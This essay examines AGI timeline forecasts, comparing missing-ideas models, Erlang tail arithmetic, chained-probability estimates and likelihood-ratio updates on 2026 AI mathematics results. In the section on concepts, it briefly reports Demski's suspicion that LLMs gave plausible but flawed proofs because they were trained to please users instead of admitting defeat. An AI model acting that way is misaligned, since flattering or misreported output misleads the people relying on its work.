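Demski accepts the first step but not Benson-Tilsen's estimate of how hard the ideas are to find. The comparison with steel is more doubtful. Between his second and third steps, Benson-Tilsen concluded that AGI was probably a long way off. Demski objected that the same reasoning would have put bridges a long way off, yet people who set out to build bridges succeeded. Benson-Tilsen agreed that having people try to build a bridge makes one far more likely, and likely to come sooner. But he said that to predict its completion to within a few years, someone would need to know what a bridge requires, and ideally to have seen its main elements work. Demski's objection therefore refutes the claim that AGI is probably far away, but not the claim that we can't predict its arrival to within a few years.

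Steel is also a poor comparison because it doesn't learn. Developers program only a tiny part of what a trained neural network can do, and the rest develops during training. So a network might acquire some of the necessary ideas before anyone understands them. Benson-Tilsen thinks today's networks acquire mostly what is already in their data, but that is a claim about those networks, not about matter in general.

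His third step depends on how one interprets the success of LLMs. Before LLMs, most people assumed that a machine would need a great deal of general intelligence to converse fluently. When LLMs did so, people concluded that they were surprisingly intelligent. Benson-Tilsen says people should also have concluded that conversation requires less general intelligence than they had thought. Demski agrees, because he too had expected fluency to come with more understanding. But he suspects that the understanding will come later, as comfort and reliability did with aeroplanes. A claim that there is no strong evidence can go out of date quickly, and this one was made before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

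In his last step, Benson-Tilsen conflates a spread-out distribution with a long timeline. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance within one year, 50% within 15 years and 90% within 200 has a very wide distribution, but its median is 2041. So if the rest of the argument is right, it supports keeping a substantial tail of late dates wherever the median falls. It also supports keeping some probability for the next few years, and Benson-Tilsen says the chance of AGI by 2030 is obviously above 0.1%.

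### The scaling view and the bitter lesson

On the scaling view, people have already found the essential ideas, and more computing power, more data and gradual improvements will be enough to build AGI. Its supporters often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that AI researchers had tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods using more computation had repeatedly beaten them. In chess, for example, programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

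Sutton's lesson is to look for ways to use computation on any problem, instead of facts about one problem. Benson-Tilsen points out in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that somebody has to invent these general methods, so some people are wrong to conclude that only computing power matters. We can't infer from the lesson how many such ideas remain to be found. Sutton doubts that LLMs are the right method. In 2025 he argued that they imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions.

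The best support for the scaling view is that many weaknesses of earlier models disappeared without anyone discovering a new principle of intelligence. Larger models also tend to learn more from the same amount of data. Demski suggests comparing an LLM to a parrot that has read the whole internet and may generalise badly simply because its brain is small. If so, a bigger network would fix the problem without a new theory. Benson-Tilsen compares this reasoning to watching the number of horses that pull a carriage double from one to eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. People did go on to build far more powerful vehicles, but they did it with engines instead of more horses.

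If the scaling view is correct and the necessary computing power is affordable, a 200-year wait is very unlikely. The probability that someone who holds the view gives to such a wait therefore comes almost entirely from the chance that they are wrong. Suppose they are 95% sure of the view, and would give a 30% chance to 200 more years without AGI if it were false. Their overall probability of the wait is then at least 1.5%, which makes it at most about 6 bits of surprise. To be as surprised as someone who gave it a probability of 0.1%, they would have to be more than 99% sure of the scaling view, or confident that people would soon find a replacement if it failed.

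### One undiscovered algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, argues that LLMs won't become superintelligent but that a different paradigm, which he calls brain-like AGI, will. It would use a learning algorithm like the brain's, which nobody has yet worked out. He guesses that once this paradigm does anything impressive, getting to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research.

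Byrnes uses LLMs to show how fast a paradigm can develop. In 2018 the approach consisted of a paper or two that few people took seriously. Seven years later, LLMs could pass doctoral examinations in many fields and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He therefore starts from about even odds that a new paradigm would go from obscure papers to AGI in seven years or less. But the measured time depends on which paper counts as the beginning. The mathematics behind backpropagation dates from 1970, and neural networks didn't transform image recognition until about 2012. Byrnes answers that researchers now have far more computing power and much better software than they did even in 2018, though some of that software would be little use for a very different kind of AI.

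Even if he is right about the speed, his timeline starts only when somebody has the idea. A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the success of LLMs is the only reason people expect superintelligence very soon. If LLMs won't lead to superintelligence, the reader sees no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's central algorithm, if there is one.

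One commenter on the exchange between Benson-Tilsen and Demski expects AGI in the 2030s even if LLMs stop improving, because many more research groups can now afford large experiments. In 2025, a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which some estimates put at about as much as a brain performs in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000. Almost no groups could afford to try out ideas at that scale before. The argument assumes that researchers haven't found the algorithm mainly because they couldn't run large enough experiments. Cheap computing helps much less if they didn't know what to try.

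If Byrnes's model is right, a lack of visible progress is only weak evidence about how far away AGI is. If AGI depends on one insight and follows quickly from it, the world looks much the same five years before the insight as a century before. Another comment on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that researchers might combine the new algorithm with existing LLMs. Progress would then be more gradual, and much of today's work would still contribute to AGI.

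### Missing components

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that LLMs lack a *world model*, a model of how things behave that an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. In 2022 he proposed a system that would learn from video as well as text. It would predict only an abstract summary of what happens next, rather than every pixel, because details such as the movement of leaves in the wind are practically impossible to predict. It would plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops this approach.

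LeCun supports this with a calculation about children. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much data as all the text used to train a leading LLM. This visual data may help explain how children manage with so little language. However, the calculation doesn't show that vision is necessary, because people blind from birth are just as intelligent.

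He has also argued that LLMs are bound to fail at long tasks because they produce one token at a time. If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, and the model can't recover, a 500-token answer has only a 0.7% chance of being right. But reasoning models notice and correct mistakes, and a model that couldn't would never have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, though if AGI is defined to exclude physical work, it matters only for mental work that depends on understanding the physical world.

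François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He doesn't count skill that a system has only because its makers gave it vast amounts of practice. To measure intelligence in his sense, he designed visual puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of them easy. Early LLMs solved almost none, but in December 2024 a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 76% and 88%, depending on how much computing it used.

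Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new problems in a way that earlier models couldn't. He thinks the remaining component is a better way to combine a neural network's pattern recognition with a search through possible programs, so that a system can build new solutions from reusable parts. In 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on unfamiliar puzzles once software preserved its reasoning, which suggests that at least part of this component is now in place. The puzzles are short and have definite answers, so the score is weaker evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar job over several months.

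Others think LLMs lack continual learning and long-term memory. Developers fix an LLM's internal settings at the end of training, after which it can learn only from its current input. A person can still be building on a small discovery a year after making it. One commenter on the exchange thinks this difference explains most of what LLMs can't do, including why they have so few insights of their own. Another, Cole Wyeth, thought in 2025 that LLMs were far worse at acting in the world than at answering questions, since Claude ran a vending-machine business worse than a teenager would. He said he would change his mind if AI could do realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. Leading models now often finish software tasks that take a person a day, though success in programming may not carry over to running a business.

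Benson-Tilsen's warning applies to all these proposals, since each is a version of "we just need X". A world model that predicts a few seconds of video may be far from one that can plan a year's work. People who name a single missing component also don't necessarily expect AGI soon. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI might take several years or a decade, but that the distribution had a long tail and that AI almost always takes longer than people expect.

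### How different a new paradigm would have to be

"AGI needs a new paradigm" can mean anything from a new training method to abandoning neural networks. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree and asks where AGI would branch off from today's LLMs. He lists the main branching points as neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind LLMs) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long reasoning in 2024.

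If AGI descends from the transformer, the missing discoveries may resemble those of 2022 and 2024, which came a few years apart. If it shares only the networks of 1967 with today's systems, researchers may have to replace half a century of work. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too, which makes a complete restart unlikely.

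It doesn't follow that little remains to be done. Humans and jellyfish both have neurons, but jellyfish are far from human. The shrinking gaps between Alexander's dates, from 43 years to two, are also weaker evidence of acceleration than they look. People forget small advances unless they are recent, so any such list will be more crowded towards the end.

The models in the table aren't mutually exclusive. LLMs might fall short of AGI, for example, but automate enough research to find LeCun's world model or Byrnes's algorithm. AGI would take a very long time only if present methods fall short and researchers, even with whatever help AI can give them, take a very long time to find the missing ideas.

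| Model | What is missing | Do the pieces come in sequence? | What could speed them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual view (Benson-Tilsen) | An unknown number of deep ideas about intelligence | Largely | More people doing original work; AI that has new ideas itself |
| Trial and error (Demski) | Several changes of method, each fairly easy to find | Partly | AI that implements and tests ideas cheaply |
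| Scaling view | Computing power, data and gradual improvements | No, apart from building larger systems in turn | Money, chips, electricity and better algorithms |
| Brain-like algorithm (Byrnes) | Mainly one learning algorithm | One discovery, then rapid development | Neuroscience and cheap experiments at the scale of a brain |
| World model (LeCun) | Learning how the world behaves, and planning with that knowledge | Partly, because planning needs a good world model | Video, robots and research outside LLMs |
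| Efficient learning (Chollet) | A way to build new solutions from reusable parts | Not necessarily | Better search through programs, and tests that reward learning |
| Many algorithms (Brooks) | Hundreds of separate mechanisms | Not necessarily | Parallel work, though Brooks doubts that the pace will change much |

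## Turning missing ideas into a distribution of dates

Combining a belief about how many ideas are missing with a belief about how long each takes to find gives a distribution of dates, and the basic calculation takes only a few lines. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen suggests starting with a mixture of Erlang distributions, then stretching it according to how many people will be doing original AI research. Davidson thought that modelling uncertainty about the number of missing achievements might be the most interesting extension of his own work.

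### Ideas found one after another

Suppose that AGI needs *k* more ideas, that people find them one at a time, and that each takes 20 years on average. Suppose also that the chance of finding the next idea is the same every year. The total wait then follows an *Erlang distribution*, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic. AGI is still missing after *t* years if people have found fewer than *k* ideas by then, and the chance of that is

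*S*(*t*) = e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*^(*k*−1)/(*k* − 1)!), where *x* = *t*/20

Over 200 years, people would find *x* = 10 ideas on average. The terms in the brackets correspond to finding none, one, two and so on. The chance of finding none is e^(−10), or 0.0045%. If AGI needs three ideas, the chance of finding fewer than three is 1 + 10 + 50 = 61 times that, or about 0.3%.

Nobody knows *k*, so a forecaster has to spread weight over several values. The weights in the table are only illustrations, and readers can replace them with weights that reflect the model of intelligence they find most convincing. The last three columns give the chance of 200 more years without AGI.

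| Ideas missing | Weight | 40 years per idea | 20 years per idea | 10 years per idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.7% | 0.005% | below 0.001% |
| 3 | 30% | 12% | 0.3% | below 0.001% |
| 5 | 15% | 44% | 2.9% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 5% | 97% | 46% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | | 16% | 2.8% | 0.03% |

If each missing idea takes 20 years on average, the probability that AGI takes more than 200 years is 2.8%, or 5.2 bits of surprise. About four fifths of that probability comes from the 5% chance that ten ideas are missing. Whether one idea or three are missing matters a great deal for forecasts of the next few decades, but it hardly changes the 200-year figure, which depends mainly on how likely the forecaster thinks it is that many ideas are missing.

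The median date is about 2062. Moving another 5% of the weight from one idea to ten delays the median by only about five years but raises the tail from 2.8% to 5.1%.

### The pace matters more than it seems to

If each idea takes 10 years instead of 20, the median wait also halves, from 36 years to 18, but the chance of waiting more than 200 years falls about a hundredfold. Ten ideas at 20 years each take 200 years on average, so the chance of waiting longer than that is close to even. At 10 years each, they take 100 years on average, with a standard deviation of 32, so a wait of 200 years would be more than three standard deviations above the average.

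A permanent doubling in the speed of research would therefore turn a modest surprise into an extreme one. The 2.8% also depends on treating the pace of 20 years per idea as known. If the pace is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 40 years per idea, the tail rises to about 6%, the average of the table's three columns, and most of that comes from the slowest pace. The tail rises because a slow pace adds far more to it than a fast one removes.

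This is also the main reason 2.8% is so far below the 65% that Davidson's recluse would give. The recluse has to learn the pace from the failures and knows of no limit on the number of ideas. Anyone who uses the mixture claims to know the pace and to be sure that no more than ten ideas are missing.

Past discoveries give a rough check on the pace. The landmarks listed in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* came about 14 years apart on average between 1967 and 2024, and at 14 years per idea the weighted tail is 0.5%. But the gaps varied widely, and the listed discoveries, which led to LLMs, may have been easier than the ones still missing. So 20 years per idea looks reasonable, but we can't rule out 10 or 40.

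In his own sequential model, Davidson instead gives each step its own unknown difficulty and treats quick success with one step as no evidence about the next, an assumption he calls "fairly unrealistic". If the same researchers, methods and funding affect every step, slow progress on the first suggests that the others will be slow too. Long waits then tend to occur together, which gives the distribution of dates a fatter tail than it would have if the steps were independent.

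### Working on several ideas at once

Ten missing ideas don't have to take 200 years if people can look for all of them at the same time. Suppose ten separate groups each need 20 years on average. The last idea then arrives after 59 years on average, and the chance that at least one is still missing after 200 years is

1 − (1 − e^(−10))^10

or 0.05%, compared with 46% for ten ideas in sequence. Even Brooks's hundreds of algorithms needn't imply centuries. If there were 300 of them, with a group working on each, the average wait would be 126 years and the chance of more than 200 would be 1.4%.

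How much time is saved by searching for several ideas at once depends on whether researchers must understand one idea before they can look for the next, and on whether there are enough capable people to form several groups. If a single community finds one idea every 20 years whichever idea it works on, letting it choose the order changes nothing, and the Erlang figure of 46% applies again.

### A pace that changes

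Benson-Tilsen suggests stretching the distribution to account for changes in the number of researchers. This means replacing calendar years with years of work at today's pace. If the number of people doing original research grew by 1% a year for 200 years, and discoveries sped up in proportion, they would do 635 years' worth of work. The chance of failing to find ten ideas would then be about two in a million.

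But Benson-Tilsen believes that more people can barely speed up a sequence of insights. Suppose the pace rises with the fourth root of the number of researchers, so that doubling it takes 16 times as many people. The same growth then adds up to only 259 years' worth of work, and the chance of failing to find ten ideas is 17%. So the size of the tail depends less on how fast the field grows than on how much the extra people help, and there is little evidence about how much they help with ideas as deep as the ones he has in mind.

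The ideas might also become harder to find. If the first took 20 years on average and each later one took 20% longer than the one before, ten of them would take 519 years on average.

AI could have the opposite effect by taking over the search. In his exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski argues that LLMs need only the abilities that matter for AI research to do this, and that their other abilities can catch up later. Suppose that ten ideas are missing, and that people take an average of 20 years to find each one. The chance of waiting more than 200 years is then 46%. If AI takes over after the first three and finds the other seven at an average of two years each, the chance falls to 0.5%. On this view, the number to estimate is how many ideas people must find before AI can find the rest.

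According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), later forecasting models, including one of Davidson's, kept Cotra's method of estimating the computing needed to build AGI but added the effect of AI automating research. This addition brings the forecast dates forward, but it shortens a 200-year wait only if the automation begins before research stalls.

### When computing power stops growing so fast

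Demski expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall after about 2030, partly because spending on computing power can only rise so far. Computing power grew 3.55-fold a year while its price fell by about 30% a year, so spending had to rise about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion system would be followed ten years later by one costing $9 trillion, nearly a third of American GDP.

If each tenfold increase in computing has a 4% chance of producing AGI, as in the example of Shulman's argument, then computing that grows 3.55-fold a year gives a chance of about 2.2% a year. If spending stops growing and only prices keep improving, the chance falls to 0.6% a year, not counting better algorithms. Davidson's 2021 forecasts based on computing power also depended on the ceiling on spending. They gave an average chance of 11% for AGI by 2036 if the largest training run reached only $100 million,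 and 20% if it reached $100 billion.

The argument is sound if the missing ingredient for AGI is some unknown amount of computing power, because then only growth in computing power brings new chances. It is weaker if the missing ingredient is ideas. Researchers find ideas partly by running experiments, and they can keep using their existing chips after spending levels off. The pace of discovery might then stop rising in 2030 without falling, and the yearly chance of AGI would drop much less.

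A short boom barely changes the probability that AGI takes more than 200 years. Suppose that ideas arrive twice as fast as usual until the end of 2030 and then return to one every 20 years. The boom adds only four years' worth of work to the 200, and the weighted probability falls from 2.8% to 2.6%. If the doubled pace lasted for two centuries, it would fall to 0.03%. Anyone who calls a 200-year wait absurd because recent progress has been fast therefore has to explain why the pace will last or why the boom is likely to end in AGI.

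### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Some forecasters estimate whether each necessary step will be complete by a given date, rather than modeling waiting times. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) takes this approach. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Their threshold was AI doing nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

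| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Robots become cheap and capable | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
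| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 41% |

Much of the pessimism comes from the definition of AGI. The definition used in this report requires no robots or mass production, and the forecast assumes that research continues undisturbed. That leaves only the first three steps, whose probabilities multiply to 3.8% by 2043 and 64% by 2100.

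The lowest figure, 16%, depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. That is at least 100,000 times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought was probably enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for a wide range around their estimate, but a reader who prefers Carlsmith's would raise the 16% considerably.

Critics of such calculations say that multiplying many probabilities together tends to give too low an answer, for two main reasons. One is that the steps are correlated. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he went on to win, by assuming that he faced six hurdles with a 50% chance at each. For example, a project might be equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, or hard, with a 10% chance at each. Before it starts, its chance of passing any one stage is 50%, and multiplying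 six of those gives 1.6%. But its true chance of passing all six is 27%, because a project that has passed the early stages is probably an easy one. After five passes it almost certainly is, so its chance at the sixth is about 90%.

The other reason is that some steps can be avoided, or success in one can make up for failure in another. A more efficient algorithm needs fewer chips, so better software can make up for lower chip production. If five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, all five will be above average only one time in 32, but their total will be above average half the time. Learning faster than people do may also be unnecessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drop this step for 2100 because an AGI invented in 2060 or 2070 would have decades to learn. An AGI invented in 2028 would have 15 years before 2043, which is long enough for a person to learn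 most jobs.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They admit that such a framework is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they deny having made either mistake. They say that their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and that the only technical assumption they insist on is that AGI would run on semiconductors. They also say that they adjusted each probability for the success of the steps before it. For example, their 46% for chips and power is much higher than it would be if AGI weren't on its way. Their risks of war and regulation are also higher, because governments would feel threatened. They offer the 41% for 2100 as proof that the framework can produce high numbers.

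The 41% shows that multiplication doesn't force a low answer, but not that the adjustments for 2043 were large enough, since any product is high if its inputs are high. The most important adjustment is for help from AI itself. If people had invented the algorithms for AGI, AI would presumably help to make chips cheaper, design robots and expand production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that this would make much difference by 2043, because steam engines, electricity and computers had all helped to improve themselves without causing an explosion in growth. They also expected the first AGIs to be expensive and unreliable. Their view was reasonable in 2023, but it is harder to defend now that AI is measurably speeding up AI research.

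The same mistake can make a long wait look too unlikely. Suppose there are four routes to AGI: larger LLMs, a new learning algorithm, an emulated brain and simulated evolution. If each has a 30% chance of failing for 200 years, multiplying as if the routes were independent gives a 0.8% chance that all four fail. But suppose there is a 10% chance of an obstacle that would defeat all four, such as people being unable to tell which experiments bring them closer to general intelligence. The chance that all four fail is then slightly over 10%, even if each route's overall chance of failing is still 30%. Anyone who estimates dates from a list of ways to succeed or ways to fail therefore has to ask what the items have in common.

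### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | How it shows in the output |
|---|---|
| Using the average number of missing ideas instead of the whole spread | The tail nearly disappears. The illustrative weights average 2.65 ideas, which gives less than 0.3% instead of 2.8%. |
| Treating the pace as known | Small changes to one input change the tail enormously, but the forecaster reports a single figure. |
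| Treating parallel work as a sequence | Adding more ideas to the list always adds decades to the average wait. |
| Extending a temporary boom for two centuries | The chance of a very long wait falls almost to zero, whatever the forecaster believes about missing ideas. |
| Multiplying probabilities without adjusting for earlier successes | The answer keeps shrinking as the forecaster divides the same task into more steps. |
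| Counting an interruption twice | Adding a separate step for war or regulation lowers the answer, although the earlier steps already allowed for delays. |
| Counting scenarios as if they were equally likely | The answer depends on which side has the longer list. |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders illustrate the last error with their own list of futures. They describe 20 without transformative AGI by 2043 and two with it, which suggests a neutral starting probability of 9%. They then point out that someone who listed two without it and 20 with it could just as well have started from 91%.

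## Which evidence should move the estimate, and how far

Davidson's recluse knows only that nobody has built AGI. We also know that AI can converse and write software, and we have to decide how much these facts should change the recluse's answer. The standard method is to ask how probable each fact was if AGI arrives by the end of 2226, and how probable it was if AGI doesn't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*.

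### Updating by likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Laplace's rule gave a 26% chance of 200 more years without AGI, which is odds of 71 to 200, or 0.355. The evidence then divides those odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds of no AGI after the evidence = odds before the evidence ÷ likelihood ratio

If the evidence is ten times as likely when AGI arrives within the 200 years as when it doesn't, the odds that AGI takes longer fall to 0.0355 and the probability to 3.4%. If it is a hundred times as likely, the probability falls to 0.35%. The table shows the same calculation for Davidson's central figure of 65%.

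| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 26% | Starting from 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 16% |
| 30 | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.35% | 1.8% |

An astonishing achievement can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If it would have been about as likely in a world where AGI is 500 years away as in one where AGI is near, it should barely change the estimate of when AGI will arrive.

The 2.8% from counting missing ideas is a poor starting point, because anyone who says that at most ten ideas are missing has already taken today's AI into account. Dividing it again to account for the evidence of recent years would count much of that evidence twice.

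Most of the striking results of 2026 are more likely if AGI is ten years away than if it is much further off, but they are about equally likely whether it is 150 or 300 years away. Laplace's rule gives a 30% chance of AGI within 30 years, 44% for the 170 years after that, and 26% for later still. If the evidence is ten times likelier in the first case than in either of the other two, the chance of a wait of more than 200 years falls to 7%, about twice the 3.4% in the table. But if 30 years then passed without AGI, the chance that it would still not exist in 2226 would be 37%, the same as without the evidence. A forecaster can therefore become very confident that AGI is coming soon without learning anything about how long it would take if that turned out to be wrong.

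### Ninety theorems and one cause

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of new mathematics, in 372 families of related results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that they resolved 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking. Suppose that each of those 90 solutions was twice as probable if AGI is near. Multiplying the ratios would give 2^90, or about 10^27, which would make 200 more years without AGI extremely unlikely.

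The multiplication is wrong because the solutions aren't independent. OpenAI had trained a model that is very good at proofs, and that model produced them all, mostly from a single prompt that told it to resolve the problem even if the problem was open. Suppose the chance of such a model by 2026 was 80% if AGI is near and 20% if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Once the first few solutions show that the model exists, we should expect the rest whether or not AGI is near, so the ratio stays at about 4 for ninety solutions or nine hundred.

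The same caution applies to results from different months and different companies. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI announced in August that an internal version of Astra had solved ten major problems, using computation that would have cost a customer roughly $2,000. Anyone who knew this should have expected more solutions by the autumn. Anthropic trains Claude by broadly similar methods, so its proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't wholly independent evidence either.

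Counts of successes should also be compared with the number of attempts. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and obtained roughly one family of results for every eleven attempts, with an average of three hours' computing for each solution. That rate is very high for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but someone who saw only the list of solutions might think the model solves every problem it tries.

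One safeguard is to use lists of problems drawn up before AI could solve them, so that nobody can choose problems to suit the machine. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) proposes this as a crude measure, using the Hilbert and Millennium problems among others, and concludes that discovery in mathematics has probably accelerated but that the value of the extra work is hard to quantify. Even a fixed list can mislead, as the mathematician Thomas Bloom's list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because somebody had found or checked the old solution.

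METR found a related pattern in computer security, where people are reporting many more software flaws than before. The increase is generally smaller for the more severe flaws, and databases of flaws that attackers exploit have grown much less. The total number of discoveries can rise faster than the number of important ones, so a count alone may overstate progress towards AGI.

### Three predictions made in advance

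It is easy to decide after an event that it fits what one believed all along. A prediction written down beforehand prevents that. In his 2025 exchange with Demski, Benson-Tilsen listed three things that LLMs probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as those people come up with;
- do insightful science on their own;
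- perform as well as the LLMs of the time after training on 300 times less data.

He gave the list reluctantly, because he thinks people sometimes demand concrete predictions to avoid thinking about an abstract claim. Still, the list is the best available test of the conceptual view.

The prediction about insightful science has fared worst. For most of the October results, nobody suggested a strategy to the model or corrected it along the way. One exception was a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which took more than the standard prompt. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region that got thinner as one moved up the plane, and the model ruled them out in a strip of fixed width. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a person who did this would win a Fields Medal at once.

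The full proof in November is more famous but a weaker test of what AI does *on its own*, because Levent Alpöge guided the AI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". If mathematics counts as a science, Benson-Tilsen's prediction has failed after little more than a year.

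There is less evidence from outside mathematics and related fields. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and failed. But physicists have been failing at this for generations, so one such attempt was nearly certain to fail whether or not AGI is near. Physics also depends on experiments, which take time no matter how well anyone reasons.

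The prediction about data appears to be holding. A third of one per cent of Llama 3's training set would still be 50 billion tokens, about 500 times the number of words a 13-year-old has heard. Benson-Tilsen later said he should perhaps have specified 1,000 or 3,000 times less data, rather than 300. He mainly doubts that a model could match the leading LLMs after training on ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by the age of 40. If that person has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words, the limit would be two billion words, several thousand times less than Llama 3 had. No publicly known model comes close to matching the leading LLMs with so little data.

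How much that matters depends on how hard people have tried. Demski once believed that LLMs need so much text because their design can't represent human concepts, so they have to memorise many cases instead. That would mean no LLM could reach even GPT-2's level on the amount of language a child gets, but the BabyLM entrants did so on small budgets. He concludes that a large, well-funded effort might reach GPT-4's level, and that companies haven't made one because they had easier ways to improve their models. If he is right, the prediction could hold for years just because more text is easy to get.

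Predictions like these can be scored. Suppose, with invented figures, that Benson-Tilsen gave each one an 80% chance of holding, and that a person who expects AGI soon gave each 40%. A failed prediction is then three times as likely on the other person's view as on Benson-Tilsen's (60% against 20%), and a successful one is twice as likely on Benson-Tilsen's. One failure and one success leave a ratio of 1.5 in favour of the person who expects AGI soon, which is less than the headlines of 2026 suggest. The remaining prediction, about concepts, could easily reverse it.

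### Proving theorems and forming concepts

A mathematician proving a theorem starts with defined objects and a precise statement to prove, and a computer can check the proof. The task of forming a good concept is harder to specify. A mathematician might notice that several unrelated arguments depend on the same unnamed property, name it, and find out over the following years whether others can use it. Current training methods therefore suit theorem-proving better than concept formation.

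Some mathematicians consider theorems the less important part of their work. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematics, and human understanding its product. Mathematicians earn credit for solving problems because solutions usually bring new understanding, and Peter Woit complains in *Slopocalypse*, a blog post on the October release, that OpenAI collected the credit without the understanding. He also notes that some of the proofs were wrong. The publisher has since withdrawn three of the manuscripts that no computer had checked, but the errors don't affect the proofs that computers confirmed.

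These objections are about what mathematics is for, but they also bear on AGI. A system could prove thousands of theorems using concepts that people had formed and still be unable to form the new concepts that AI research needs. Noam Brown of OpenAI made a similar point in August when he said that his company's model, Astra, wasn't building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

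The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't yet settle whether AI can form concepts. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code for a proof-checking program, without an explanation that people could follow. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof didn't explain why. Others have since cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, and Defector reports that leading mathematicians are starting to understand it. They may find an idea in it that they can use elsewhere, or only a very long chain of familiar steps.

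Demski expects the two abilities to develop together. He argued that as theorems get harder, a model can keep improving only if it invents new abstractions while reasoning about the problem. He has already been right on a related question. In 2025 he found that when he asked LLMs to prove something new, they tended to produce a plausible argument with a basic error, usually assuming the conclusion. Newer models still made errors, but they were harder to spot. He considered that LLMs might be unable to extend their knowledge to new cases at all, but suspected instead that developers had trained them to please the user rather than admit defeat. A proof checker rejects an argument that assumes its conclusion, so the verified proofs of 2026 show that the problem wasn't fundamental.

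People will probably disagree about whether AI has formed a concept even after it has. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) pointed out that correct new results aren't very hard to produce but interesting ones are, and researchers judge interest partly by taste and fashion. A fair test would therefore rely on what mathematicians do, such as how many AI-made definitions people with no connection to the developer use in their own papers three years later. That test would leave the prediction about concepts open until about 2029.

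### AI that does AI research

Results in AI research bear more directly on the date of AGI than results in mathematics, because they can change how fast people find whatever is missing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, working alone, completed tasks that its researchers gave them in the course of their work. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed.

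| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

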